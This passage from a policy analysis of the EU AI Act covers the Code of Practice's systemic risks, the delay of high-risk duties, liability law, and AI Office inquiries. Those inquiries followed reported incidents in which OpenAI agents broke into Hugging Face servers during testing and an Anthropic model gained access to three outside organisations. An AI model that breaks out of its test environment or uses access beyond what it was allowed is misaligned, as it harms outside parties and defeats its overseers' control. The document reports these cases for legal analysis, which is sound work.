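The critics have a much better case when it comes to the Code of Practice, to which the Act leaves the details of these duties. The Commission had independent experts draft the Code, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the law.

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyber attacks; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The list later became shorter, although ALLAI, the Dutch organisation that Dignum helped to found, had called it insufficient in its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024). ALLAI had also asked how the Commission's AI Office would keep the list current when so much had changed in three months.

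| Text | Loss of control | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | On the main list, as loss of human oversight | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Every signatory must assess it | Moved to a list of risks for possible consideration |
| Final text, July 2025 | Every signatory must assess it | Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights, then decide which are systemic |

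The final text of the Code requires providers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception and power-seeking, which alignment researchers also study.

Civil society groups objected that the third draft made fundamental rights optional, and Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that the drafters were changing a decision that elected lawmakers had already made.

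The legal argument for the change is that a systemic risk must be specific to very advanced capabilities, while a crude program can discriminate as easily as an advanced one, as happened at the Dutch student finance agency. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and the preamble mentions discrimination, so the drafters did not have to make the change. The final text partly reversed it. A signatory must now consider discrimination, though it can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

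The Code is the clearest case in EU law of extreme risks ranking above a present harm. Fear of extinction may not have caused the ranking, because AI companies also wanted a shorter list and had their own reasons for resisting duties on discrimination. A weaker duty on the company that trained a model does less damage if the rest of the Act already applies strict rules to the organization using it, such as a welfare office.

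### The postponement of the high-risk duties

Those strict rules, however, don't apply yet.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits |
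| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The Commission proposed the later dates in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital law, and Parliament and the member states agreed on them in 2026. Public authorities that already use a high-risk system have even longer, until August 2030.

For now, a company with a very advanced model has to assess whether people could lose control of it, while a benefits office doesn't yet have to assess what its fraud software does to families. On timing alone, this is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. Other laws protect those families to some extent. The Dutch Data Protection Authority used privacy law to fine the tax authorities €2.75 million in 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal. But the fine came years after the harm, and the AI Act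 was supposed to make authorities look for such problems beforehand.

The recorded reasons for the delay were practical and economic, and none concerned extinction. The Commission said that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, and that many member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. It also wanted to cut costs for business. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had named the AI Act among the rules that burden technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year halt that would also postpone the duties for general-purpose models. People who fear extinction had no reason to support that request, and more than 120 civil society organisations opposed the Commission's package as an attack on digital rights.

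The postponement of the high-risk duties seems to have resulted mainly from arguments about competitiveness, with poor preparation contributing. A critic could still point out that the Commission got a Code for a handful of AI companies finished in under a year while the standards that would protect millions of benefit claimants slipped, which may reflect its priorities. But separate European standards bodies were writing those standards, in large committees that had to reach consensus, and the work would probably have been slow whatever anyone thought about superintelligence. Campaigners who want the duties back on schedule would gain little by persuading people to stop talking about extinction.

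### Liability for defective AI

The AI Act lets regulators punish companies that breach their duties, but it doesn't by itself compensate anyone. Compensation comes through liability law, where Europe has had one advance and one setback.

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product must prove that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving this is excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

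The Directive also responds to the learning machines that worried Andreas Matthias. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The family whose robot dog learned to gallop into a child could therefore probably claim compensation, even if nobody was to blame. But a manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

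The law covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't have helped the Dutch parents get their benefits back. It wouldn't help Hugging Face either, since only individuals can claim.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped some of these victims by making it easier to sue over AI harms that did involve fault, including discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry had lobbied against it, and the Commission was by then promising to reduce regulation. The campaign for lighter rules also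 reduced the protection people get from the high-risk duties.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The chapter on systemic risk is now being tested too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing, the AI Office asked both companies for documents. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office judged what they provided voluntarily to be insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that these requests, the first under the Act, covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

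According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a more cautious spokesperson, who said the Commission has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies. A company that has broken the rules could be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

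But the rules may not apply, because Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, and most of OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers such testing.

The Commission could reply that the incident involving Hugging Face's servers counts as testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2 doesn't exempt. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents inside. A stronger reply is that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission may argue this, since Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure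 to assess risk during internal research. Both companies have also signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act to activities that the Act excludes.

Even the stronger reply has a weakness, because Article 55 binds the providers of models on the European market. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models there, so the Commission can argue that a dangerous test was part of developing a product for Europe. That argument would be much harder to make about a model that a company trains in California, uses only for its own research and never sells.

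For most of the harms on Dignum's list, it makes sense for the law to apply only once someone puts a system to use. A fraud-detection model can't stop anyone's benefits while it stays in the laboratory, and researchers need room to test bad ideas. But waiting doesn't make sense for an agent that can get out of the laboratory on its own, because it could do harm before anyone puts it to use. Evaluations under the AI Act also cover one model at a time, an approach Fortunato criticises, so they could miss how OpenAI's agents built on each other's work in July.

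Lawmakers could bring such tests under the Act without regulating every experiment. The duty to notify the Commission about a very large model already applies once a company knows that training will cross the threshold. Companies usually know this before training ends because they have to reserve the computers in advance. The duties to contain a model and report serious incidents could start when the duty to notify does.
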